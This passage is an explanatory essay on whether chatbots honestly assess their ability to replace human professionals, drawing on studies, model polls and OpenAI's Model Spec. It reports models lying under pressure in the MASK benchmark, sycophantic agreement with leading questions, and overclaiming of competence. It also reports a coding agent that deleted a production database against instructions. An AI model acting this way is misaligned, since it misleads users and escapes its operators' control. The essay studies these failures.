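# How honestly chatbots judge their own limits when asked whether they can replace human professionals

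## What the question means and what an honest answer needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developer first trains it on a large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, then trains it further to give useful replies. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product that lets people use a language model through a chat window. The company also gives the model standing instructions and, often, tools such as web search.

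People ask chatbots whether they could replace a teacher, a doctor or a lawyer. The reply is a self-assessment, meaning any statement a model makes, in words or as a number, about what it can or cannot do. Its honesty matters because it may affect which career a student picks or which software a school buys. But "can you replace a teacher?" combines several questions, and a reply can be right about one and wrong about another.

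### Ability, permission and demand

It is fair to say that AI can match a radiologist on a test of common abnormalities, but not that it can do the job. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, AI models beat humans on benchmarks (standardised tests of AI performance) but struggle to repeat the result in hospitals. Regulators and medical insurers hesitate to approve or pay for fully autonomous systems, and reading scans takes up only a minority of a radiologist's working time. Average pay in the specialty reached $520,000 in 2025, over 48 percent more than in 2015.

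The question of whether a chatbot can replace a professional can be split into five: whether it can do the tasks, how reliably it can do them outside a test, whether it may hold the responsibility, whether it should do the work at all, and whether employers will let it. Responsibility includes the licence, liability when something goes wrong and the duty of care (the legal obligation to look after the people one's work affects). Only the first two questions concern what the chatbot can do. The others concern law, morals and hiring, where it has no inside knowledge and can only report on the world.

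One sentence from ChatGPT shows how easily these run together. Erren (2024), in *Patients, Doctors, and Chatbots*, quotes it from 2023: "I am not a substitute for medical advice or professional judgment". Erren, a physician, comments that this "should be a fact", because doctors are the only authoritative providers of medical advice. That is a point about authority, and it would stand even if the chatbot's advice were excellent. A patient could easily read the same sentence as a warning about quality. (Erren does doubt the quality too, but on separate grounds, such as invented facts.)

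In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano argues that somebody has to be open to being sued, fired or publicly blamed, and that an AI agent is not. He grants that AI could acquire such standing in principle, but company registries, professional licensing and courts that compel testimony took centuries to build, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

Whether AI should do a job is another question. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports a survey by Simon Friis and James W. Riley of 2,357 American adults, covering 940 occupations. Participants rated a sample of jobs twice, once for AI as it stood and once for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations in the first case to 58% in the second. Opposition to automating the work of clergy,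 childcare workers and therapists persisted however good the imagined system was. A survey can't settle what is right, but this one shows that many people distinguish between whether AI can do a job and whether it should.

Employers mostly hire people for whole jobs. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends both on which tasks AI can do and on how costly it is to split a task off from the rest. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Michelle Yin complains that public discussion combines partial automation, higher productivity and job losses into a single indicator of "exposure".

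### Who "you" is

The word "you" has at least three readings: the bare model, the product with its tools, and AI in general some years from now.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example of an honest admission: a language model should acknowledge that it cannot process visual data without external tools. That is correct for a text-only model, but from a chatbot that accepts photographs of homework it would be false and would needlessly discourage a parent from using the chatbot.

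The mismatch doesn't require the model to be insincere. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for AI speech, gives the analogy of a company spokesperson who says something she believes but other staff know is false. One might say that the company lied even though she didn't. A model could likewise describe itself in good faith while the firm that connected it to a calculator, or disconnected one, knows the description is wrong.

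The third reading turns a self-assessment into a forecast. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, made a forecast about an industry when he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months (quoted by Garicano). A chatbot asked about itself can answer with the same kind of forecast, and tests of the system the user is talking to are then irrelevant to the answer.

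### Honest and accurate are different things

Suppose a chatbot tells a school that it can mark essays as consistently as an experienced teacher, and gives the same answer when asked neutrally in several ways. Its claim is then sincere, whether or not trials show it to be correct. If its marks turn out to be less consistent than the teacher's, the chatbot is mistaken but not lying.

Suppose the model always rates its marking below a teacher's under neutral questioning, and makes the confident claim only when the instructions ask for a sales pitch. The pitch is then insincere, and it is either wrong because the marks are inconsistent or right by accident because they are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a stock philosophical example of the second case, taken from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner sends his interrogators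 to a cemetery, believing that his comrade is hiding elsewhere, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true.

Checking only whether a chatbot's claims are true misses lies that happen to be true and treats honest mistakes as lies. Mistakes and lies also need different remedies. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) separates self-knowledge, a model's awareness of what it knows and can do, from self-expression, its ability to put that faithfully into words. Better self-knowledge would correct a chatbot that is mistaken about how well it can mark work, but wouldn't stop one from knowingly exaggerating its abilities in a sales pitch.

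*Truthful AI* states the relations in logic. For every statement $S$:

$$\text{Honest: states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

$$\text{Undeluded: believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{Truthful: states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because its statements match its beliefs and its beliefs match the facts. A truthful system can still be dishonest or deluded, as the prisoner example shows.

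All of this depends on the word "believes", which is awkward to apply to a program. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They first give the model a prompt that rewards a falsehood about some fact, and then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions where the answer is yes or no. If the answer given under pressure contradicts the neutral ones, it counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the researchers record "no belief".

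Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the test covered checkable facts such as the American poverty rate, not the models' own abilities. The results still give some reason to think that accuracy and honesty are separate properties in practice as well as in theory.

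Honesty, in this sense, is agreement between what a model says and what it otherwise shows it holds true. In most cases, a model may well have no belief about whether it can replace a human professional. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it has no stable belief for the answer to match or contradict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar point in general terms, saying that honesty has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

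Two more terms describe the direction of an error. Overclaiming is stating or implying more ability, reliability or authority than the system has. Underclaiming is stating or implying less ability than it has, including saying it can't do a task that it can. Neither term implies a motive, so a model can overclaim without any intent to deceive.

### A teacher's job in four tasks

A schoolteacher's work includes explaining fractions, marking essays, noticing when a pupil is in distress and supervising a class, which are different enough to be useful examples. A hypothetical chatbot product in an English school accepts typed text and photographs, has no camera or microphone in the classroom, and keeps no memory between sessions. A checkable answer might look like this, with figures invented to illustrate the form.

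On fractions:

> When I'm shown a photo of a ten-year-old's wrong working, I name the actual mistake and explain it correctly about 95 times out of 100. I can't tell from "ok, got it" whether the pupil understood, so I suggest setting another problem afterwards.

Two maths teachers and a hundred exercise books could test that. The answer is also narrow in a useful way, because explaining one mistake is less than teaching. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* looks at a larger task, adapting methods and materials to pupils' varying needs, and places its demands on language, problem solving and social interaction at level 4 or 5 of the organisation's scales, among the highest. (The OECD calls these early judgements tentative.)

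On essays:

> When I use your mark scheme to mark typed essays of about 500 words, my mark is within one grade of an experienced teacher's about 85% of the time. I have no figure for handwritten work. A teacher has to take responsibility for the marks.

The 85 means little without knowing how often two experienced teachers come within one grade of each other. The last sentence is about law. *The Education (Specified Work) (England) Regulations 2012* reserve planning lessons, delivering them, and assessing and reporting on pupils for qualified teachers and a few other categories of person. "Delivering" explicitly includes computer-aided techniques. In maintained schools, support staff may do this work to assist a teacher, under that teacher's direction and supervision, according to The Key's *Teaching assistants*, a guide for school leaders. None of the categories seems to fit software, so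 a chatbot could lack the legal standing to be the assessor however well it marks, though the official website warns that it has yet to apply some amendments to the text.

On distress:

> If a pupil types that she wants to hurt herself, I flag it about 98 times out of 100. I miss about half of the vaguer hints, and roughly one flag in five is a false alarm. I can't see when a pupil has stopped talking to her friends. A named member of staff needs to receive every flag.

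Misses and false alarms need separate numbers, because most pupils are fine on most days and a system that never flagged anybody would score well on overall accuracy. In January 2026 the Department for Education updated its product safety standards for *Generative AI* in education, and Schools Week's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* quotes the education secretary's aim that pupils reach human support when they need it. The standards therefore call for software to detect distress and a person to respond. In the staff summary of *Keeping children safe in education* (2026), the department tells staff to follow their school's procedures and to know its designated safeguarding lead, the colleague in charge of child protection.

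On supervising the class:

> No. I have no body, and in this product I can't see or hear the room.

No percentage is needed.

The overall score depends on how the four answers are combined. If the chatbot scores 99% on three tasks and zero on supervision, the average is 74%. Multiplying the scores, which makes sense if the job fails whenever any part fails, gives zero. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) makes a similar argument about the steps within a high-stakes task, where one critical failure can destroy the value of the whole, but it uses a weighted sum to combine tasks into an occupation. Neither averaging nor multiplying is obviously right for teaching, because a chatbot that can't supervise leaves part of the job undone, but a school can hire somebody else to do that part.

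By splitting the job, the school may lose the connection between its parts. Garicano notes that a radiologist who has spoken with the patient reads the scan better. A teacher who marks a pupil's essays is presumably better able to notice when the writing turns bleak. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that whether AI ends up doing a step in a workflow depends partly on which steps come before and after it, so the share of steps AI can do may be misleading.

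### Why "I can assist but not replace" says so little

The statement "it assists a maths teacher and does not replace her" is true of both a pocket calculator and the imagined chatbot. It would also be true of a system that did everything a teacher does except stand in the room. Because the statement fits systems with such different abilities, a user learns very little from it about which kind they are talking to.

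The phrase "assist but not replace" also gives little information about jobs. Travel agents still exist despite online booking, but Garicano cites figures that put their employment more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. US government projections show employment of accountants and auditors growing by 5 percent through 2034, and employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks shrinking by 6 percent. The phrase fits both occupations, so it wouldn't help a student choose between them. In a model by Garicano and colleagues, AI can either help with one task in a job or do that task alone while a human does the rest. The phrase covers both arrangements, even though the second can leave workers much worse off.

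A slightly longer version can err in both directions: "I can help with lessons, marking and pupil support, but I cannot replace a teacher." For the imagined chatbot, "pupil support" overclaims if a head teacher takes it to include noticing a silent child. "I cannot replace a teacher" underclaims if she concludes that a teacher must be present whenever the chatbot explains fractions. Although each word is defensible, she could still buy the product to notice silent children, which it does badly, and not use it to explain fractions, which it does well.

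The stock phrase is not dishonest under the narrow definition in *Truthful AI*, provided that the model states nothing it disbelieves. *Truthful AI* points out that a system that makes no statements at all also meets this definition. Philosophers call it paltering when a speaker makes a true statement in order to mislead, but nothing in the stock phrase reveals such an intention. The paper's broader standard fits better. Under it, a system should be clear and informative, avoid misleading with true statements, and be open about the limits of its knowledge. The phrase falls short of that standard even when it is true, because the asker still doesn't know which tasks she could hand over, how often they would go wrong, or who would have to check the work.

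## What chatbots answer when asked directly

ChatGPT began answering "I can assist but not replace" soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022. Within a year, several academics and at least one surgeon had asked the chatbot what it could do in their own line of work and published the replies. OpenAI has changed the underlying models many times since, so these conversations are dated, but they still make up much of the published record of direct answers.

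### Interviews from 2023

In February 2023, Subhashis Banerjee, a professor of computer science in India, published *ChatGPT Interviewed* (Banerjee, 2023), a transcript he had edited together from two conversations with ChatGPT. He asked whether it was good or bad that students all over the world were using it for assignments, but never asked whether it could replace him. ChatGPT listed some benefits and dangers and concluded that people should use systems like it "as a supplement to, rather than a replacement for, traditional teaching and learning methods". Later it said that it could give students "accurate information and knowledge about historical events", but that students who relied on it alone would understand less history.

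Banerjee admits that his questions to ChatGPT were leading, and five of the replies open by telling him that he is correct. ChatGPT agreed when he suggested that it had no capacity for deductive reasoning, and again when he suggested that it couldn't form hypotheses. When he mentioned reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning (adjusting the model according to people's feedback on its replies), it agreed that OpenAI did. He then asked the same thing more bluntly, and it said that this was not a standard part of its training. Banerjee wonders whether ChatGPT was only mirroring his opinions.

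In May, Li, a surgeon in Ningbo, China, asked ChatGPT about its possible uses in medicine. *Exploring the clinical capabilities and limitations of ChatGPT* (Li, 2023) paraphrases the reply, which named three shortcomings: AI was too immature to fully replace a doctor's knowledge and skills, biased training data could make its results inaccurate, and patients' private data might leak. Li then asked how to choose chemotherapy for stage II colon cancer, and ChatGPT made many errors. It improved after several reminders about risk factors for the cancer returning, but still didn't recognize that stage II cancer has not spread to the lymph nodes. The shortcomings it named were reasonable, but a patient could not have guessed from them that ChatGPT would get cancer staging wrong.

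In *Using ChatGPT in Education*, Loos, Gröpler and Goudeau had ChatGPT write a SWOT analysis (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) of its own use in education. They judged that it understated its weaknesses, above all its tendency to present invented facts as true (hallucination), which students have trouble noticing because they are new to their subject. They also noticed that ChatGPT put the whole responsibility for preventing misuse on the user. They conceded that more specific prompts might have produced a better analysis. When they asked whether it could be a co-author, it declined: "I am simply a tool that can assist you in generating text". Banerjee had received nearly the same description, "simply a tool created to assist and serve".

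*Application of ChatGPT in the Teaching of Physics to Bachelor's Students* (Podlasov and Matviichuk, 2023), the most useful of the early studies, compared ChatGPT's claims with its work. The chatbot claimed that it could explain concepts to university students, solve problems and advise on exam preparation. It also offered to help their teachers with explanations, teaching material and research. The researchers tested it with questions on all of these except research. It quite often made inaccurate statements, some of them fundamentally wrong, even on fairly simple physics. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was best used to develop students' critical thinking. Their article presents the most striking errors, which show that ChatGPT overclaimed but are a poor guide to how often it was wrong.

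### Modest about the role, confident about the task

ChatGPT's answers seem to disclaim the professional role while claiming the ability to do the work. If this pattern were general, it would matter to users, because the disclaimers about the role might make the claims about tasks sound more believable.

None of the four studies shows the whole pattern. Banerjee found ChatGPT modest about replacing traditional teaching and confident about historical facts, but didn't check the facts. Li got a modest answer about doctors and then bad advice about chemotherapy, but ChatGPT hadn't first claimed to be good at choosing chemotherapy, unless answering instead of declining counts as an implied claim. Podlasov and Matviichuk report a claim about tasks and a failed test of it, but no answer about replacing physics teachers. Loos and colleagues report the refusal of authorship and an analysis they found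 too kind to its subject, but the latter finding is the judgement of three readers, not a measurement.

Some replies don't fit the pattern. ChatGPT was modest about the tasks it could do when it told Banerjee that it could neither deduce nor form hypotheses, but his own introduction says it seems to do both. Either it was understating its abilities or it was agreeing with whatever he suggested, and the transcript doesn't show which.

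The pattern is a reasonable guess about ChatGPT in 2023, assembled from parts of different conversations. Even one conversation that showed the whole pattern would prove little, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently the next time. Banerjee found his two sessions "remarkably consistent", but if ChatGPT gave the "supplement" answer only 70 percent of the time, it would still give it twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). To be 95 percent confident that at least 19 replies in 20 agree, a researcher would need about 59 matching replies with no exceptions, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. More repetition would not have fixed Banerjee's other problem, which was that his question was leading.

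### Repeated questions to newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeatedly asked current models whether they could replace a teacher, a doctor or a lawyer and reported how often they gave each answer. Two studies are similar enough to be informative.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compares models' trust in people with their trust in software. For each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music, the researchers asked each model 100 times to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100. In mid-2024, all eight models gave the human a higher average rating. The gap ranged from about 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to about 31 for Llama 3 70B.

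The same models then placed bets. Each model saw ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One predictor was right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The expert was the better one in half the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so an unbiased model would have bet on each about equally often. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models picked the algorithm in 69.9 percent of cases. Most had stated more trust in humans but favoured the algorithm when betting, sometimes when it was clearly worse.

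This looks like a failure of honesty, saying one thing and showing another. It may be a milder problem, because the ratings came with no information about performance while the bets came with plenty, and the researchers accept that the two formats are hard to compare directly.

In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with six newer models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. The average gap in stated trust between the human and the algorithm had shrunk to almost nothing, and the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than before. They had also become much better at betting on the more accurate predictor. Direct answers about replacing professionals may have shifted in the same direction, in which case the modest answers from 2023 are a poor guide to what a chatbot would say now. This is a guess, because the models were rating "an algorithm" and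 not themselves.

The other study, *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026), used survey questions about AI in schools. The researchers told GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4 Fast to answer as a schoolteacher would. They tested each model in two versions, one of which did more step-by-step reasoning before answering. The models rated five statements about benefits (for instance, that AI helps teachers write lesson plans) and five about risks (for instance, that it endangers the privacy of student data). The researchers compared these ratings with those of 278,383 real teachers.

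Every model overstated the benefits, scoring close to or above the average in the most enthusiastic country. Most overstated the risks too, and GPT-5.2 scored higher on risk than the most worried country. The models typically answered like a teacher who sees both very large benefits and very large dangers, a combination the researchers found in no country. Telling the model which country it taught in changed little. It brought Gemini 3 Flash somewhat closer to real teachers on benefits and moved one version of Claude 4.5 Haiku slightly further away.

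None of the ten statements mentions replacing teachers, so the study can't show how these models would answer that question. It does show that current models can give very consistent answers. Tao and colleagues ran each of the eight versions ten times, and six gave the same answer every time on at least seven of the ten statements. A single conversation with a current model may therefore be more representative than the arithmetic about Banerjee's two sessions suggests, at least when the wording is fixed and the answer is multiple choice. But the consistent answers were wrong about teachers, so asking again would not have exposed the error.

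### Wording, profession, language and asker

Small changes in a question's wording can reverse the answer. Opper, an AI software company, runs online polls in which several models vote and give their reasons. All four models in its poll *AI will take over jobs* voted yes, but all four in *Will AI lead to permanent widespread white collar job loss*, which set a limit of 15 years, voted no. GPT-5.4 took part in both and explained its yes by pointing out that the claim was about "jobs" and not "all jobs". It also voted no "in the absolute sense" in *Will AI put white collar workers out of work?*, because AI would remove some tasks and roles but not office work as a whole.

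The three questions are about different claims, so GPT-5.4 didn't contradict itself. A careful economist might also answer yes, no and no. But two managers, one asking the first question and the other the second, could come away with opposite ideas about whether to hire, and neither would know how much the wording had affected the answer.

Bo and colleagues found a wording effect that is closer to self-assessment. When they repeated their 2024 trust ratings with different names for the software, the models trusted "an expert algorithm" more than "an algorithm", and they gave the least trust to "an LLM (large language model) agent", the label closest to describing the models themselves. The researchers describe this check only for the older models, and it would be worth repeating now that the general preference for humans has almost gone.

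There is less evidence about specific professions. The newer models in the trust study still preferred human experts for subjective and interpretive tasks, so one might expect them to be more modest about replacing therapists than accountants. In an Opper poll on whether AI will replace at least 70 percent of jobs, one answer listed nurses, teachers and judges among the jobs that are hard to automate fully. An answer in another Opper poll was that AI can assist doctors with diagnosis but can't replace their relationship with patients. Both are forecasts about AI in general, from single runs, and models don't all give the same forecasts. Asked whether AI will replace most human jobs, Claude Opus 4.6 voted yes and argued against the other models, according to Opper. Nobody seems to have asked the same model the same replacement question about a range of professions and compared the replies.

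Podlasov and Matviichuk only assume that the language of a question affects how accurately ChatGPT answers students about physics. This assumption leaves open whether a chatbot is more modest about teaching in Ukrainian than in English.

No study seems to have tested whether a teacher who fears for her job gets a different answer from a manager who wants to cut staff. Tao and colleagues told the model that it was a teacher, not that a teacher was asking the question. Bo and colleagues mention a hiring manager who consults ChatGPT about layoffs, but only to show why the subject matters, and they didn't vary who was asking. A cheap experiment could keep the question the same, change one sentence about the asker, and compare the answers.

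### Models that rate themselves

Some researchers have asked current models what they are like, even if nobody has systematically asked them about replacing professionals. In September 2026, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as competent and incompetent or obedient and rebellious (*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*). In a separate request for each pair, the model had to give a whole number from 0 (the first word fits completely) to 100 (the second word fits completely). The researchers told it to rate its usual behaviour in conversation, not what it could do in theory.

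The traits came from an online quiz in which people had rated 2,000 fictional characters, so the researchers could see which characters each model resembled. One of the closest matches for GPT-5 was Data, the scrupulously ethical android in *Star Trek*.

They also charted how eight models, one from each developer, rated themselves on the twenty traits that developers mention most in their own documents about their models. Nearly all the models placed themselves towards the knowledgeable and competent ends of the scales. Their ratings differed much more on traits such as obedience and leadership.

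"Nearly all" deserves some caution. Llama 4 is one of the eight, and its full profile lists "incompetent" among its most prominent traits, alongside both "kind" and "traitorous". Among the models outside the chart, Qwen3-14B gave itself a low IQ. Prama and colleagues have a way to check whether such a profile hangs together. They predicted each of a model's ratings from its other 463, using the way traits go together in the fictional characters. They then correlated the predictions with the ratings that the model had actually given:

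$$C_i = \text{corr}(x_i, \hat{x}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of ratings from model $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted list. A high value means that the model describes a character whose traits fit together as they do in human ratings, but the description may still be false.

The values ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 for Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. No other model reached 0.5, and several were close to zero. Three of the eight models in the chart (Llama 4, OLMo 2 and Qwen3-32B) scored below 0.1, so their ratings may be little more than noise, and a high score for knowledge from one of them is almost no evidence of a settled self-image. The finding is much firmer for the other five models in the chart, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

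Even for those five, a high rating is hard to interpret. The competence scale doesn't specify a task, so a high rating may not reflect any judgment about teaching fractions. The study made only one request per trait, so there is no way to tell how much a second answer would have differed. It also gives two different settings for the randomness of the replies, which makes it harder to repeat.

They go further and warn readers not to take the self-ratings as "neutral measurements of model character", because the ratings come out of the same training that shapes everything else the models do. Knowledge was also the trait they counted most often across the developers' documents, with competence and obedience tied for second. This overlap is a reason not to treat the ratings as independent evidence of ability, though it doesn't show that developers trained the models to rate themselves this way.

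Prama and colleagues argue that the ratings are too flattering, citing documented failures. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In April 2026 the founder of a software company reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted his entire production database in nine seconds, against explicit instructions. These incidents show that such systems can fail badly at things they claim to be good at. Without a count of successes, however, they don't show how much any given model overrates itself. At least one of the systems that invented legal citations, Google's Bard, isn't among the 22. The study also doesn't compare each model's rating of itself with its error rate on the same questions.

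Opper's 2026 poll, *Can you rank yourself (and explain your choice) on this scale*, asked models to rank themselves among skilled adults on non-physical tasks from many fields, which is easier to check. Of the 37 votes, 16 were for the top 1 percent, 16 for the top 10 percent and four for the top half. DeepSeek V3.2 put itself level with or slightly above an unskilled person. One reason it gave was that it isn't conscious, which has no obvious bearing on how well it does a task. No model claimed to be better than everybody.

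Each model voted once, and Opper didn't check the votes against performance, so no single vote means much. Some of the reasons are also weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, justified its place in the top 10 percent with bar exam results from models "similar to me". Still, anyone who used the votes to choose between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would have picked the weakest of the three. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a relative of the model that Banerjee interviewed in 2023, put itself in the top 1 percent, while the other two, which are far more capable, chose the top 10 percent.

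## Where a model's statements about its own abilities come from

A language model normally has no record of its past results, so it can rank itself in the top 1 percent without checking how well it has done. It produces a self-assessment the same way it produces any other text, based on the writing it learned from, its developer's later adjustments, the product's instructions and the conversation so far. It may also have some access to its own inner workings, but the evidence suggests this access is weak, and it would reveal little about how well the model could do a whole job.

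### Text written before the model existed

A model's training text can't include its own exam scores or a trial of it in a school, because nobody can test the finished model until training ends. The text does include a great deal of writing about earlier systems, which were generally weaker. A model that continues "language models struggle to..." in the usual way will list the faults of those systems, and may end up denying abilities it has. If it cites evidence, the evidence tends to be about related models, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro justified its high ranking with the exam results of similar models.

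Old text can also cause overclaiming, because products sometimes lose features. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed canvas, a ChatGPT feature for writing and coding, from GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. A chatbot that relied on older descriptions of ChatGPT would still offer canvas.

Another possible source is hype about AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) suggest that public writing increasingly associates AI with growth and innovation, which would lead models to predict good outcomes for anything labeled "AI". They offer this as a possible explanation for their results but don't test it. If they are right, the same training text could lead a model to make modest claims about what language models do now and optimistic ones about what AI will do soon.

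The evidence for any of this is indirect. Bo and colleagues found that stated trust in algorithms caught up with trust in human experts between 2024 and 2026. Newer text about better systems would explain that, but so would several other things that developers changed in the same two years. A cleaner test would train the same model twice, once with writing about AI and once without it, and compare how the two versions describe themselves.

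### Training on preferences

After the first stage of training, developers usually adjust a model using comparisons. People, or another model acting as a judge, see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A common method gives each reply a score $r$, chosen so that the scores predict the judges' picks:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula predicts that judges will pick A about 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the model to produce replies with high scores.

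The truth of a reply affects the formula only to the extent that judges notice it and care about it. Suppose one reply is "I can mark these essays reliably" and the other includes an error rate and a caveat that there is no figure for handwritten work. A judge who has no marked essays to compare can't tell which is more accurate, and may well prefer the simpler one. Enough choices like that would teach the model to overclaim. If the company told its judges to reward caution, the model would instead learn to issue disclaimers regardless of how well it marks essays.

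Trabelsi and colleagues, citing earlier research on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), suggest that preference training favours answers that seem helpful, ambitious or agreeable. They don't test this suggestion either. If they are right, a manager who hopes to cut staff would get a confident answer, but a teacher who hopes to keep her job might get a modest one.

Release notes show that users' tastes affect how much a chatbot hedges. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would give fewer unnecessary caveats, and said the update directly reflected user feedback. The update also cut "overly declarative phrasing", so the aim was not simply to make the model sound more confident. Users can tell more easily that a caveat is annoying than whether it was needed.

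### OpenAI's written rules

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, whose first version dates from 2024, according to the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The October 2025 edition has a section on expressing uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance it considered outdated, so parts of the October 2025 text may no longer apply.

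Under the October rules, a model should mention its uncertainty whenever that would, or should, affect what the user does. It should be more explicit when a mistake could cost money or cause injury. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking alone doesn't determine how confident a model should sound. Suppose that the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points (the numbers are invented), and that the model has a probability $p$ of being right. Its expected scores are

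$$\text{confident: } 4p - 2 \qquad \text{hedged: } 2p - 1 \qquad \text{no answer: } 0$$

A confident answer then scores best when $p$ is above one half and silence scores best when it is below, so hedging never scores best. If a confident wrong answer loses 6 points instead of 2, the confident score becomes $8p - 6$, and hedging scores best when $p$ is between 50 and about 83 percent. Two developers could share OpenAI's ranking and still produce models that differ greatly in how boldly they describe their abilities, because one penalizes confident mistakes more than the other.

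In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks about a difficult maths problem. Replying "This question is too hard for me" counts as a violation, while two failed attempts followed by an apology count only as a minor issue. This seems sensible for maths, since the user can see that the attempts failed. It is riskier for professional work, where a failed attempt may look like a success. For example, a parent may not spot the error in an explanation of fractions.

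OpenAI also tells its models to avoid percentages when expressing uncertainty, unless the user or developer asks for them, and recommends "I think" or "it might be" instead. A measured error rate is arguably a fact about the product rather than an expression of uncertainty, but a head teacher who wants one should probably ask for it.

Some self-descriptions are more or less scripted. OpenAI wants its model to treat the question of whether it is conscious as open, and counts both a flat yes and a flat no as violations. The company calls the recommended reply "a practical choice we made as the default behavior" and says it believes the reply reflects the current scientific consensus. Such a reply is therefore evidence of what OpenAI decided rather than the result of the model examining itself.

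OpenAI also partly dictates what its models say about replacing professionals. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When a conversation with one of these users shows credible signs of risk, the model should make clear that AI "can provide guidance and information, but cannot replace real-world care". A model that follows this rule will give this warning however well or badly it performs as a counsellor, though the warning may be good advice for a teenager in trouble. In the Spec, OpenAI also calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", which resembles the 2023 description of ChatGPT as "simply a tool". The 2023 replies came before the first Spec, so they can't have been copied from it. Both probably reflect how the company already wanted people to see its product.

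One of OpenAI's three stated aims for its Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. That aim gives OpenAI a reason to have ChatGPT disclaim professional authority even when its advice is good, though a disclaimer made for that reason can still be true.

OpenAI's models don't always follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of how well they comply, which used 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent.

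Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such conversations happen. Some of the improvement since GPT-4o was to be expected, because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained that model. With fewer than three prompts per clause on average, the test can't reliably measure how well a model follows any single rule, such as the one on uncertainty. The model that scored highest also did the grading, which raises a worry about favouritism that the researchers reduced, but didn't remove, by checking the grading instructions against human judgements.

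### System prompts and settings

Users usually can't see the system prompt, a company's standing instructions to a model. These instructions can correct outdated information from training about the model's abilities by telling it which tools it has. They can also make the model claim more or less ability, depending on who writes them.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Below all of these are guidelines, which context can implicitly override. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. The October section on uncertainty is a guideline, so a company selling a tutoring app could tell the model to sound sure of itself, and this would not break that guideline, although the Spec also covers honesty.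 Some companies go further and assign the model a persona with professional credentials.

In January 2026 OpenAI used a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and more likely to adapt its tone to the context. A researcher who interviewed ChatGPT before and after that change might have mistaken the new manner for a change in the underlying model's self-assessment.

Other settings affect ability directly. That same month OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning in two of its modes, because users preferred faster replies. It also unintentionally shortened reasoning in a third mode, meant for longer reasoning, and restored it on 4 February. Less reasoning may well mean more mistakes on hard questions. A model can't learn about such a change from its training text, so its description of itself would have stayed the same even if its performance fell.

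### The conversation so far

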